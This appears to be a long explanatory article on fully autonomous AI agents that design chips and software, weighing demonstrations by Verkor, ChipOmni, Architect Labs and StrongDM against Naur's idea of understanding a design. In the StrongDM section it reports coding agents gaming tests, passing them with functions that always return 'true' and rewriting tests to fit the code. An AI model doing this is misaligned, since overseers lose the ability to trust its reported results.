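# Fully autonomous AI engineering agents and the loss of human understanding of designs

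## What would it mean for AI to do the engineering, and what is it to understand a design?

An engineering agent is an AI system that plans and carries out design steps with real tools, checks its results and tries again when they fall short. Developers have applied such agents particularly to chips and software, because these designs exist as computer files and other programs can do much of the checking. Under full automation, people would state a product's goals and limits, and agents would design, build and test it. Until now, people had to work out a design to produce it, so someone understood at least part of it. With agents, a design can be produced without anyone understanding it. How much understanding is lost depends on what "doing the engineering" covers and what counts as understanding a design.

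### A page of goals and a finished product

The start-up Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word requirements document for a small processor core. The core had to run RISC-V, an open instruction set (the basic commands that a processor obeys), with a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz and the highest score the agent could reach on CoreMark, a standard speed test. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), who work for Verkor, report that the agent worked alone for twelve hours and produced several variants that can run at 1.48 GHz, according to the design tools' timing analysis. It delivered each variant as a GDSII file, the kind of layout file that factories use to make chips. The paper covers the work only up to the layout.

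The software equivalent, as Phoenix puts it in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, is to write a specification, leave for twelve hours and come back to see whether the tests pass. A few teams go further. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) describes a team at StrongDM where nobody looks at the code the agents write and people spend their time on ways to show that it works.

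Verkor's 219-word page contains design decisions as well as goals. It prescribes five pipeline stages and the type of circuit for the processor's registers, specifies when inputs arrive in each clock cycle, and names the simulator to test against. Only someone who already knew how processors work could have written it, and *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), on the agent's next version, lists the need for very precise specification among the first version's limitations. The company says the agent also added features nobody had asked for, including a fast multiplier and a way to settle branches early. A vaguer page would leave more of the engineering to the agent.

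### From specification to release

Chip design starts from a specification of what the chip must do and within what limits of speed, power and area. Architects then choose the main parts and how they work together. Verkor's processor, for example, uses a pipeline, in which up to five instructions are at different stages of completion at once. Designers write the architecture as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in the language Verilog, that describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle.

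Verification checks the RTL against the specification. Engineers build a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the design and monitors its outputs. When possible, they compare the outputs with those of a reference model, an implementation they already trust. Verkor's agent used Spike, a RISC-V simulator, as its reference model. In one test, a value that the processor wrote to its registers differed from Spike's. The agent traced the signals cycle by cycle and found that after a jump the processor still executed an instruction it should have discarded.

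Physical design comes next. Synthesis software turns the RTL into logic gates, place-and-route software positions the gates on the silicon and wires them together, and timing analysis checks whether every signal arrives before the clock ticks. If some arrive late, the designers may have to change the RTL and verify it again. The finished layout goes to sign-off, where a named person or body formally accepts the design as fit for release, and then to tape-out, its release to the factory.

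Errors after tape-out are very costly, and this shapes the work before it. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a single tape-out costs up to tens of millions of dollars, and that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, with verification often accounting for more than half of the spending. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys agents in electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design and check chips, and puts verification at 60 to 70 percent of the development cycle. The EDA vendor Synopsys (2026) estimates that the front-end work of producing clean, tested RTL for a large system-on-chip takes four to six months. Verkor and Synopsys both have a commercial interest in automation, but nobody in the trade seems to dispute that checking a design costs more than writing it.

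The software flow has similar steps, but a team that finds a bug after deployment can usually ship a correction. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) describes the agentic form of this flow as a closed loop. Engineers' requests, incidents and user complaints enter a queue. An agent takes an item from the queue and builds a change inside a "harness", meaning its sandbox, tools, memory and the rules that decide when the job is finished. Tests and security scans run automatically, and the change then reaches a review gate, the one decision point. After approval it is deployed, and monitoring produces the next round of requests. In what Osmani calls a light factory, a person has a say in the architecture before the agent starts and reads the changes before they ship. In a dark factory, no person writes or reads the code. The name comes from manufacturing, where robots run some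 plants with the lights off, and the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro uses it for software made this way.

Nearly all the checking in both flows is verification rather than validation, which checks whether the specification, and so the product, is what people need. Agreement with Spike can show that a processor executes RISC-V instructions properly, but not that anybody wanted a processor with those features at that speed. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, separates a software system's goals from its code and from the team's shared understanding of both, and notes that tests may pass while the product behaves wrongly. An agent that writes its own tests from a mistaken specification will produce this result, and more testing against the same specification will not reveal it.

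### Four ladders and four top rungs

Companies and researchers usually describe how much of such a flow an agent does alone on a numbered scale, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars. In 2013 the US road-safety agency NHTSA set out levels 0 to 4 for self-driving, and around the same time the Society of Automotive Engineers proposed a similar scale with the top level split in two. As Templeton explains in *A Critique of NHTSA and SAE "Levels" of self-driving*, a level 4 car drives itself only in the places it is rated for, while a level 5 car copes with every situation a human can handle.

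Shapiro's scale for programming, which Willison summarises, keeps the numbers 0 to 5. For chips, Krishnamoorthy (2025) describes five levels from his employer, Synopsys, in *How AI is Supercharging Chip Design Workflows*. Cadence, a rival vendor, gives five different levels in *Understanding Agentic AI and Its Future in Autonomous Design* (2025), and Zang and colleagues propose L0 to L5.

| Level | Shapiro (programming) | Synopsys (chips) | Cadence (chips) | Zang and colleagues (chips) |
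|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Autocomplete and snippets pasted from a chatbot | – | – | Manual design; the person operates the tools |
| 1 | "Coding intern": boilerplate, with full human review | Assistants write scripts and design files | Machine learning tunes existing design tools | Assistant; the person asks questions |
| 2 | "Junior developer": the person still reviews every line | Agents act on specific areas of the workflow | Chat interfaces answer queries and generate code | Copilot; the person accepts or rejects |
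| 3 | "Developer": AI writes most code, the person reviews full-time | Many agents work in coordination | Reasoning models split up a problem and iterate with tools | Task autonomy; the person sets the goal of a task |
| 4 | "Engineering team": the person works on specifications and plans | Agents judge results and refine the flow | Agents work together across tools and platforms | Flow autonomy; the person defines the intent |
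| 5 | "Dark factory": specifications go in, software comes out | The engineer enters a product specification and receives a subsystem | Agents write RTL, constraints and testbenches; the designer keeps overall direction | Self-evolving system; the person observes |

Level 5 means something different on each scale. For Shapiro, it is the point at which the process becomes "a black box that turns specs into software". Synopsys defines it by inputs and outputs, and the output is a subsystem rather than a whole chip. Synopsys' *How AgentEngineer™ Technology Will Transform Engineering Workflows* describes the same level more loosely, as a state in which engineers rely on agents for a great many tasks. Cadence compares the designer at level 5 to a driver who chooses the destination and intervenes when necessary. Zang and colleagues reserve L5 for systems that improve themselves, so they rate a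 complete run from RTL to layout as only L4.

Other ladders add to the inconsistency. *From Pragmas to Partners* (2026), on high-level synthesis (generating circuits from ordinary program code), also puts agents that improve their own design tools at L5. It comes closest to keeping the distinction used for self-driving cars, since its L4 agents stay within a bounded domain and its L5 agents work across architectures. *Large Processor Chip Model* (2025) has three levels, and at the top one the system gives people detailed explanations of its design decisions, which is nearly the opposite of a black box. Verkor's processor would probably be at level 4 on Zang and colleagues' ladder and near level 5 on Synopsys's, while its level on Shapiro's would depend on whether anybody read the Verilog.

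Vendors use "fully autonomous" just as freely. In July 2026, Synopsys (2026) applied the phrase to an agent that only runs verification. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, an industry analyst's note (Burke, 2026), reports that all three leading EDA companies announced agents that month that work for long stretches by themselves. A stricter definition is more useful. An agent is fully autonomous if, given a specification and tools, it carries a design through every remaining step to a releasable result without a person making, correcting or approving anything along the way. "Releasable" means a layout ready for tape-out or software ready to deploy. An agent that does this only for verification is autonomous in verification. The definition does not cover how good the result is or whether a person studies it afterwards.

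### What it is to understand a design

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly build a theory, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, to mean the knowledge a person needs to do something well and also to explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it.

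Naur named three abilities that a programmer who has the theory holds beyond anything in the documents. First, the programmer can relate the program to the world, saying which outside activity each part matches and where the program deals with each relevant activity. Second, the programmer can justify why each part is the way it is. Third, the programmer can meet a demand for change in a way that suits the existing design, because he or she sees how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur thought that no list of criteria could capture this sense of resemblance, just as none can capture how people recognise a face or a tune. He therefore claimed that documents alone cannot pass the theory on.

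One of his two cases concerns a group that wanted to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The newcomers received the full program text, written design discussions and personal advice. They repeatedly proposed additions that would have wrecked the program's structure, although the documentation discussed that structure at length. The original group saw the problems at once and offered simple solutions within the existing design. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without such advice, the old structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

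The other case supplies a fourth test, the ability to find faults. The producer of a factory monitoring system of about 200,000 lines had fault-finders who had worked with it full-time for years. They diagnosed failures almost entirely from memory and the annotated program text. Programmers at the sites where the system ran had documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly met problems that the fault-finders solved easily. Explaining a failure is a different skill from adding a feature, and it may be the one people need urgently when no person wrote the design.

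Naur's evidence is thin, consisting of two episodes from his own experience or from people close to the events. nrinaudo's reply, also titled *Programming as Theory Building*, objects that Naur shows only that the theory helps people change code, which hardly anyone would dispute, and not that programming *is* theory building. The objection seems right, but the four tests need only the weaker point. Naur's claim that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible" is more doubtful. He later calls such a revival costly and likely to yield a somewhat different theory, which is more believable.

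Naur called a program dead once the team that had its theory broke up. A dead program may still run and give useful results, but when someone asks for a change, nobody can respond intelligently. A program written by a fully autonomous agent may never have had such a team. Naur described the theory as something human beings have, but he tested for it by performance, and an agent could in principle pass those tests. People could then ask the agent about the design, but they would not understand it themselves until some person or team had learned the theory from its answers and could pass the tests too.

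The words "or team" matter because no one developer understands all of a large system, and software never required it, as Storey points out, drawing on field studies from the 1980s. A team needs enough shared understanding to change the system safely, and Storey calls the erosion of that understanding cognitive debt. So an agent's design isn't objectionable just because no individual could explain all of it. The fair comparison is with a team in which somebody can answer for each part and the others know whom to ask.

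### Where the person stands

A human is *in* the loop when they must approve a step before it takes effect. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), for example, agents wrote and modified all the RTL of a processor and tested it in simulation and on a reprogrammable chip. A human set goals at each stage, proposed directions such as running several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop.

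A human is *on* the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene, as with Cadence's level 5 designer. Zang and colleagues also expect agents to move engineers from in the loop to on it, but they use "in the loop" to describe an engineer who carries work from one disconnected tool to the next, rather than one who approves the work. "Taking the human out of the loop" can therefore mean that engineers no longer do this chore or that they lose their veto, which is a very different change.

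In the third arrangement, a person only sets goals. Verkor's run comes close, since the requirements document was the only user input. But the company ended the run after the agent had used a certain number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), so people still decided when the design was finished. At StrongDM, people also shape the tests and tools that the agents use to check their work. Someone who never reads the code can therefore influence it a great deal through the specification and the checks. Whether that influence is enough depends on how much the checks catch.

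### Four separate claims

An agent can do the work whether or not a person reviews the result. At Shapiro's level 3, for example, AI writes most of the code and a person spends the whole day reviewing it.

A design may be quite ordinary even if nobody has chosen to spend time reading it. Verkor said it would publish the RTL of its processor, a five-stage design of a kind that engineers have known for decades, and any of them could then study it.

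The claim that nobody *could* understand a design is much stronger than the claim that nobody does. It means that competent people with enough time, the full design and good tools would still fail Naur's tests. The fact that no one has tried is not evidence for it. Practical cases will often fall between the two, where people could in principle recover the theory but doing so would take more work than starting again, which is what Naur recommended for dead programs.

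Control over a design or an agent is the power to stop, correct or withdraw it. Understanding helps with this but does not guarantee it. A chip maker may understand a flaw perfectly and still be unable to remove it from chips already in use. People can also have control without understanding, as when a program that no living engineer can explain runs on a server that any administrator can switch off.

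## How far can agents design a chip on their own?

Agents can now take a small processor from a written specification to a finished layout without human help, and more than one group has demonstrated this. In larger projects, people still supply the architecture, the constraints or the final approval, and the runs with the least human involvement have all stopped before manufacturing. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell these agents, so it matters what each company measured.

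### Twelve hours at Verkor

Design Conductor runs many sessions of a language model, gives them design tools and a shared memory, and divides the work among them. Besides the 219-word page, the agent had the Spike simulator, the RISC-V manuals, a compiler and a knowledge base on chip design whose contents Verkor does not disclose. The agent first expanded the page into a design proposal that set out what each of the five pipeline stages does, when the pipeline must wait, and how one instruction's result can go straight to the next without passing through the registers (forwarding). It kept revising the proposal until the end, even after it had timing results from the layout tools.

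Before the agent wrote any Verilog, one of its sessions reviewed the proposal. For the multiplier, the session worked through seven instruction sequences cycle by cycle, including one in which a branch arrives while a multiplication is still running. It approved the design with two major and three minor concerns. The reviewer and the designer were parts of the same system, so the review could have missed a misunderstanding they shared.

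The agent then wrote the modules, each with its own testbench, and moved on only when a module passed. Next it joined them into a processor and built a larger testbench that ran whole programs and compared the registers and memory traffic with Spike's. This testbench exposed the bug with jumps. The third register write should have put 0x3224 in register x2, but the processor had written 0x300c to x5. The agent converted the simulator's record of every signal into a table, wrote a Python script to search it and decoded the instructions around the error. The processor had detected the jump correctly, but the logic that should then have cleared the pipeline did not work. Krishna and colleagues report that the agent repaired the fault and tested again, as it did with every mismatch.

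Once all the test programs passed, the agent worked on speed. The critical path, the slowest chain of logic between two clock ticks, limits how fast the clock can run. The agent's first forwarding circuits made this path too long. It discovered this only from the timing reports, then rewrote the RTL to shorten the path. It also built processors that lose one cycle after a taken branch and others that lose two, took each to a full layout, and concluded that the one-cycle design was fast enough.

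The best version reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5 percent below the clock-rate goal. It scored 3261 on CoreMark, or about 2.2 points per megahertz. Verkor compares its performance on that test to that of an Intel Celeron laptop chip from 2011. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* lists 2.57 points per megahertz for VexRiscv, an open-source core designed by people, though with different memory and compiler settings. The agent produced a competent small processor of a familiar kind. Verkor also calls the processor Linux-capable, but it does not report running Linux, and the programs it names in its tests are small ones such as CoreMark.

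Nobody has manufactured the processor. Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that Verkor had validated it only in simulation and laid it out with ASAP7, an academic design kit that models a 7-nanometre-class process. A factory would need a new layout made with its own kit, so Verkor overstates the result by calling it ready for tape-out.

### A missing line

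One line of Verkor's page required the processor to average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. When Verkor left it out, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower on branches and forwarding. Spike could not reveal the slowdown because it models what instructions do, not how many cycles a design needs for them, and a processor that wastes cycles can still give the right answers. With the line in place, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench and checked that the processor met the limit.

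The page also included the goal of getting the highest possible CoreMark score, which should have ruled out slow branches anyway. Apparently the agent needed a number it could test against, not just a general goal. An experienced processor designer would know without being told that cycles per instruction matter.

The agent made other mistakes that a good designer would avoid. When the design missed its timing target, the agent once started adding pipeline stages before looking for a simpler cause. Another time it reasoned that fewer dependent lines of Verilog would give a shorter critical path, as if the code ran line by line. The agent corrected these errors after the timing tools exposed them, though this took extra time and tokens. No tool could check the design against a requirement that nobody had written down. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects will remain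 critical for guiding such systems.

### From a specification to a concept

Verkor rebuilt the agent around models released in April 2026 and described the result in May. The agent's most ambitious test was VerTQ, an accelerator for running language models. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate values in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. Google's TurboQuant algorithm compresses this cache. VerTQ does the compression in hardware and does part of the model's computation directly on the compressed data.

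Some people in the industry had objected that the models behind the first agent had probably seen open-source RISC-V cores during training. Verkor calls the objection specious. The objection seems reasonable for a five-stage pipeline, which any processor textbook covers. It applies less to VerTQ, since Verkor knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant, though the agent did have the research paper and a software implementation to work from.

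The biggest change is who writes the specification. For the first processor, people fixed the pipeline and the interfaces, and the agent implemented them. For VerTQ, they described a concept, gave the target device, clock rate and number formats, and asked the agent to consider how to structure the block. In about 80 hours, it explored architectures, wrote its own detailed specification, RTL and testbenches, and connected a simulation of the hardware to vLLM, a program for running language models. It also placed and routed the design for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic users can reconfigure after manufacture. The finished design has 5,129 floating-point units and took about twelve times as many tokens to produce as the first processor. Many of the reasons for its structure came from the agent, so anyone who wants to justify each part must first learn those reasons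 from what the agent wrote.

In Verkor's other three designs, the agent did not always have this freedom. For a network switch, people wrote detailed instructions about packet formats, counters and buffers. For an encryption core, a person made the main choice and the agent worked out the details. *Design Conductor 2.0* credits the agent with choosing very different structures for the core's two versions, one for an FPGA and one for a 7-nanometre process. But a person had already written in the printed instructions that the FPGA structure would be too slow for the 7-nanometre version, which would need deep pipelining.

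Testing was the weakest part of the VerTQ project. The agent compared the hardware with a software reference by running all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, but only with a context of 64 tokens, or about two or three sentences. Verkor did not have enough simulation servers to test longer contexts, and estimates that a server farm or an emulator could allow perhaps 32,000 tokens. The short context leaves a serious gap because the device is meant to manage a store that grows with the text. Rounding errors that build up over a long text, for example, might never appear in such a short one.

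The comparison also needed interpretation, because the agent had used low-precision arithmetic to save hardware and its results differed slightly from the reference. The agent had to trace each discrepancy to its cause. Most were reasonable trade-offs of accuracy for hardware savings. One was a real bug, a polynomial in the exponentiation circuit that was too inaccurate for some inputs, and the agent replaced it. The agent therefore made the engineering judgement about which differences were acceptable in its own design.

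Verkor names human review as the major bottleneck. The only remedy it offers is for designers to think through speed, power and area before the agent starts. This may reduce unpleasant surprises, but it doesn't mean anyone understands what the agent then builds. The agent is also slow to answer questions about its design, and sometimes searched and rechecked the code for 20 minutes to answer something as simple as how many floating-point units there were. Because review is so slow, a company in a hurry will be tempted to do less of it.

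### What other groups have managed

Verkor discloses neither the models it uses nor how its system is built, so results from outside the company are valuable. *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* (Hsu, 2026) describes how an unaffiliated researcher did something similar with a publicly available Claude model, one workstation and a $200-a-month subscription. The agent built a simple processor and a five-stage one, and laid out both at 100 MHz in SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. It then moved the five-stage design to ASAP7, where it reached 1.50 GHz on the first attempt and 1.55 GHz after a search with tighter timing constraints. The designs passed all 40 tests in a standard RISC-V set at every level of checking, including simulation of the gates after layout. The agent took 2 hours and 34 minutes in all, and its tokens would have cost $9.80 at normal prices.

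Hsu's core lacks the multiplication instructions that Verkor's has, so the clock rates are not quite comparable. The work also took four runs, and Hsu presumably chose their order and targets. But the result is good evidence that designing a five-stage processor no longer requires a special system or much money.

*ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) went further with less human involvement. People specified a design in three stages, in ordinary language, and did not intervene after the start. The agent first built a minimal processor, then a five-stage one, and finally added memory and circuits for communicating with other devices to make a very small system-on-chip. It solved 12 recorded problems, including syntax errors in the start-up program and repeated mismatches on the input and output pins. During routing, manufacturing-rule violations fell from 82,385 to zero. The final layout,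 with about 224,000 logic cells, passed all the physical sign-off checks, which test whether a factory could make it and whether it matches the circuit.

The 25 MHz target was undemanding. A clock cycle at that rate lasts 40 nanoseconds, and the slowest path had almost 24 nanoseconds to spare. Caution is also warranted because ChipOmni writes many of its own checks and is not very good at it. In a benchmark with an older model, GPT-4o, its first testbench agreed with a trusted one about faulty designs in only about half the tasks. In another, the formal properties it wrote caught 18 percent of planted faults. Competing systems scored lower on both measures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically tested limits on what the agent may do with the tools and files it can reach.

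People were much more involved in the FPGA project at the University of Tokyo, where a researcher set the direction and approved the work. The project produced the most advanced processor of this group. It can execute instructions out of order, handles up to three at once and runs at 130 MHz on a real board. It scores 5.61 CoreMark points per megahertz, 12 percent more than the published figure for NaxRiscv, an open-source core, but uses more than twice as much logic. For three of the improvements, the team recorded at least 11 messages from the researcher to the coordinating agent, which then issued 18 tasks and 24 reviews to the agents doing the work.

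In the Tokyo project, a short test also missed a slowdown. The agents had changed the way the processor predicts branches, and a test of 10 CoreMark iterations suggested that this had made it faster. But over 8,000 iterations on the board, it needed 10 percent more cycles, because from iteration 238 on it was stuck in a slower state. A second predictor, which decides when an instruction must wait for earlier memory writes, had started making instructions wait unnecessarily. Since the processor now always waited, the predictor never received the feedback that would have corrected it. An agent found the cause, and the team kept a fix. The run on the board showed the slowdown more than three hours before the full simulation confirmed it. VerTQ's test with 64 tokens could miss a similar problem.

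### What the vendors' agents are for

Engineers at large chip companies are more likely to encounter agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, whose tools they already use. At the Computex trade show in June 2026, Cadence presented its ChipStack agent as a fully autonomous virtual engineer at Level 5. Cadence's *The Rise of the Autonomous Engineer* (2026) describes an agent that takes a design from specification through verification with minimal human intervention, refers critical design decisions to engineers and leaves them the final sign-off. It does not cover physical design. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, Rob Knoth of Cadence called the demonstration "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and placed most of the company's agents at an advanced Level 4. His narrower claim is easier to defend, because ChipStack may be autonomous in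 verification but nobody has shown it designing a chip from start to finish.

Synopsys covers more of the flow. Its AgentEngineer family includes one agent for verification and another that handles physical design from the first floorplan to the sign-off checks. The company also claims Level 5 for them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, Anand Thiruvengadam of Synopsys said that people would still set the guardrails and control the crucial approval checkpoints. That keeps a human in the loop, at least formally, and customers can add further checkpoints and remove them as they gain confidence. Synopsys plans general availability by the end of 2026 and reports more than 50 customer engagements, but when it announced the agents in September, it had not named any customer using them in production.

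Siemens, which doesn't use numbered levels, has separate agents in its Questa One toolkit for writing RTL, planning verification, debugging and two kinds of code check. Its Fuse agent coordinates at least nine of the company's tools, from circuit design to manufacturing checks.

The vendors' speed figures vary widely, and all of them come from the vendors or their customers. Cadence's claim of a fortyfold gain is based on one verification loop at Nvidia, which went from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys claims up to fifty times faster verification than its own flow without agents. But in March it put the gain for the whole path from specification to verified RTL at two times, or five in select cases, and its customer Fujitsu reported 10 to 30 percent higher productivity in writing RTL. These figures measure different things, but the pattern makes sense, because agents can greatly speed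 up a loop of simulation and repair while the rest of the project still takes time.

Physical design gives an agent much less feedback to learn from. Knoth said that a single tool run can take days or weeks, and that the results involve trade-offs instead of a simple pass or fail. In *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer*, Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026) report that their agents placed large circuit blocks on two test designs and got better timing than a human expert or two commercial tools, although some signals still arrived too late in both designs. They warn that an agent may complete a layout flow and still deliver an unusable result, and that a poorly chosen score may teach it to relax constraints. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 115 agent systems in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, point out that the tool or engineer at the next stage may have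 good reason to reject output that passed the agent's own checks.

### Redwood, Frostbite and Jalapeño

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, has made the boldest claims about complete chips. In August 2026, it presented Redwood, an accelerator for AI in robots and drones, as the first AI chip designed entirely by AI. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company says its system then produced and verified the RTL, along with the firmware and other low-level software, in under two weeks, and that the first version it moved from simulation to an FPGA had no bugs.

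The press release also announced that Redwood outperforms Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots, but this claim depends on a forecast that Redwood would generate 49 tokens per second at half the Jetson's power if Samsung made it in an 8-nanometre process. On the FPGA, Redwood generated 12.1 tokens per second with a small language model, while the Jetson Orin Nano generated 28, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026). FPGAs are slow, so this result is a poor guide to how a finished chip would perform. R&D World explains that Architect Labs calibrated the forecast with its FPGA measurements and compared it with a real Jetson. The company says it is working towards production at TSMC, a different manufacturer, so even an accurate forecast might not fit the chip it eventually builds. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project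 "a prototype and a projection", which seems fair.

Three months later, Architect Labs let its agents choose the architecture too. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (2026) describes Frostbite, a processor with a new instruction set. It runs programs as graphs of small operations, many of which can execute at the same time in any order. People picked the workloads it had to run well. The agents read research papers, built models in Python, settled on one idea, and then wrote the specification in a formal language that a proof checker can process. They tried 58 changes to the design and kept 37.

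The company reports that Frostbite does 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core of similar size. It says it cannot name that core for legal reasons. The advantage was 6.02 times on the 10 workloads used to tune the design and 3.83 times on the 15 held back until the end, with a range from 1.15 to more than 23. The held-out tests make the result more credible, but they also show that the agents partly fitted the design to the tuning set. All the figures come from a simulated 7-nanometre design.

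In Frostbite, an idle part of the chip can also take over waiting work from its neighbour, a feature that no person specified. The company recognised it at once as work stealing, a technique engineers have long known, so people could understand the feature even though no person had designed it. It is also a sign of how much the agents' role has grown since Verkor's first run, when people had already chosen the number of pipeline stages.

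OpenAI's Jalapeño, an accelerator for its own AI work, is further along but less autonomous. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* calls it probably the strongest example in real silicon. OpenAI says AI helped with implementation, verification and searching design options, and that the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out. It reports that AI improved one type of multiplier by 56 percent over a human baseline and reduced the area of the matrix units by 10 percent. OpenAI has not claimed that AI invented the architecture, and its engineers evidently stayed in charge. The reported improvements are to individual blocks, so they do not show how much AI contributed to the nine-month schedule.

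### From layout to silicon

The word "designed" can refer to a simulation, a layout, a working FPGA or a manufactured chip. The projects above reached very different points.

| Design | What people contributed | Furthest point reported |
|---|---|---|
| Verkor's first processor | A page with the main architectural choices | Layout in an academic kit |
| VerTQ | A concept, a research paper and existing software | Placement and routing for an FPGA; tests in simulation |
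| Hsu's processors | Probably the order and targets of four runs | Layouts in a 130-nanometre process and an academic kit |
| ChipOmni's system-on-chip | A specification in ordinary language | Layout that passed sign-off checks |
| University of Tokyo processor | Goals, directions and approval throughout | Running on an FPGA board |
| Redwood | An architectural specification | Running on an FPGA |
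| Frostbite | The choice of workloads | Layout with simulated performance |
| Jalapeño | The architecture, and engineering throughout | Tape-out |

AI has contributed to chips in production. By 2024, Google had used AlphaChip, which learned by trial and error to arrange circuit blocks, on three generations of its AI processors. An older Synopsys product, DSO.ai, which searches for better settings of the design tools, has been used in more than 100 production tape-outs. Both systems improve the physical form of a design after people have decided its function and architecture. ChatCPU, a language-model platform that helps people design and verify processors, reported a RISC-V tape-out in 2024, but this does not show that the platform worked without human help.

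In their December 2025 survey, Zang and colleagues wrote that no language-model agent had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without a human in the loop. The 2026 projects described here have not changed this. Those with the least human involvement have no manufactured chip, and Jalapeño, which has taped out, had engineers involved throughout. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that AI had cut the time needed to move a library of basic circuits to a new process from ten months for eight engineers to one night. He also said that Nvidia was still "a long way" from having AI design a new graphics processor end to end.

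The cost of a tape-out is probably one reason so many projects end with a layout, and even experienced human teams often find faults in their first silicon. Estimates can also be far off. Power estimates from the fast model that Frostbite's agents used to try out ideas were off by up to almost 250 percent until the agents adjusted the model to match the circuit design, and nobody has yet compared that circuit design with a real chip. Architect Labs hopes to have Redwood made, and Wang and colleagues expect to fabricate and test designs from ChipOmni. A working ChipOmni chip would be a better test of autonomy than a working Redwood chip, because ChipOmni's agent had no help after it received the specification, whereas two architects had already decided what Redwood should be.

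## How far can agents build software that nobody reads?

Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so code written by agents can reach users much sooner than chips designed by agents. Some of this code already runs on millions of devices, and a few teams have stopped reading what their agents write. How well unread code works depends largely on what a team can check it against. The strongest results come from projects that reproduced the behaviour of an existing program. For new products with unread code, almost all the evidence comes from the people who built them.

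### StrongDM's two rules

StrongDM makes software that controls who can use a company's computer systems. In July 2025 its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, formed a three-person team to find out how far it could get without writing any code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) writes that the team's rules forbid people to write code or review it.

According to a StrongDM post, people first specify what the system should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter, and the agents take over from there. The company released Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of its software factory, as three specification documents without any code, and suggests that users give them to their own coding agent.

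The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. An agent can pass a narrow test with a function that always returns "true". If the tests are stored with the code, the agent can also rewrite a test to match whatever the code does.

McCarthy's team therefore switched to scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. The team often stores them outside the codebase, away from the agents that write the code. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back part of their data and use it only to test the finished model. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the arrangement to hiring an outside team to attack the product, an expensive practice that works well for ordinary software.

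Much of StrongDM's new software contains language models, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. Instead of a pass or a fail, the team calculates what it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

A language model helps judge the runs. If it accepted 980 of a hypothetical 1,000 runs, satisfaction would be 98 percent. That might be fine for a program that drafts messages. For access control, it matters a great deal whether the other 20 runs were merely clumsy or gave someone unauthorized access, but both lower the score equally. McCarthy does not say what score the team requires before release.

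Software that manages permissions has to work with services such as Okta, which handles company logins, and Slack, so the scenarios also need versions of those services to run against. Thousands of test runs an hour would exceed the real services' usage limits, and some failures would be dangerous to try on a live system. So the agents built imitations of Okta, Slack, Jira and three Google services, which the team calls its Digital Twin Universe. Willison, who visited in October 2025, understood that the team gave the agents the public documentation for each service's API (the interface other programs use) and had them build a program that responded the same way. Jay Taylor of StrongDM later added that the target was full compatibility with the client libraries developers already use to connect to the real service.

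This seems a sensible way to test at scale, but it adds a new source of error. If the real Okta behaves differently from its documentation and client libraries, the software may pass every scenario and still fail at a customer's site. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* also objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and judges it, so it may miss the same fault both times.

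### What has come of the factory

When Willison visited, the team was three months old and already had working demonstrations of its agents, its imitation services and a swarm of simulated users. He noted that they had chosen to build security software, "the last thing you would expect" people to build from unreviewed code. The cost put him off. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, or about $20,000 a month, and Willison doubts that many companies could sell enough to justify it.

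StrongDM does not seem to have published any figures since then on defects, outages or security holes in the factory's software, and McCarthy does not identify any factory-built product that customers are using. Outsiders can at least inspect the published code of CXDB, a store for agents' conversation histories, which runs to about 32,000 lines. In the Hacker News thread *Building Attractor*, an anonymous reader reported several likely bugs after a few minutes with the code, but admitted to not knowing its purpose well. According to a separate comment in the thread, the instructions referred to a ready-made software package that apparently did not exist. These comments are weak evidence, but anyone who tried the instructions once would have noticed the missing package.

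Delinea (2026), a security firm, announced on 5 March that it had completed its purchase of StrongDM. Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* reports that by June, Taylor and Navan Chauhan, the team's third member, had left to start a company. Its writer had doubted that anyone could produce high-quality software quickly and at scale with nobody reading the code.

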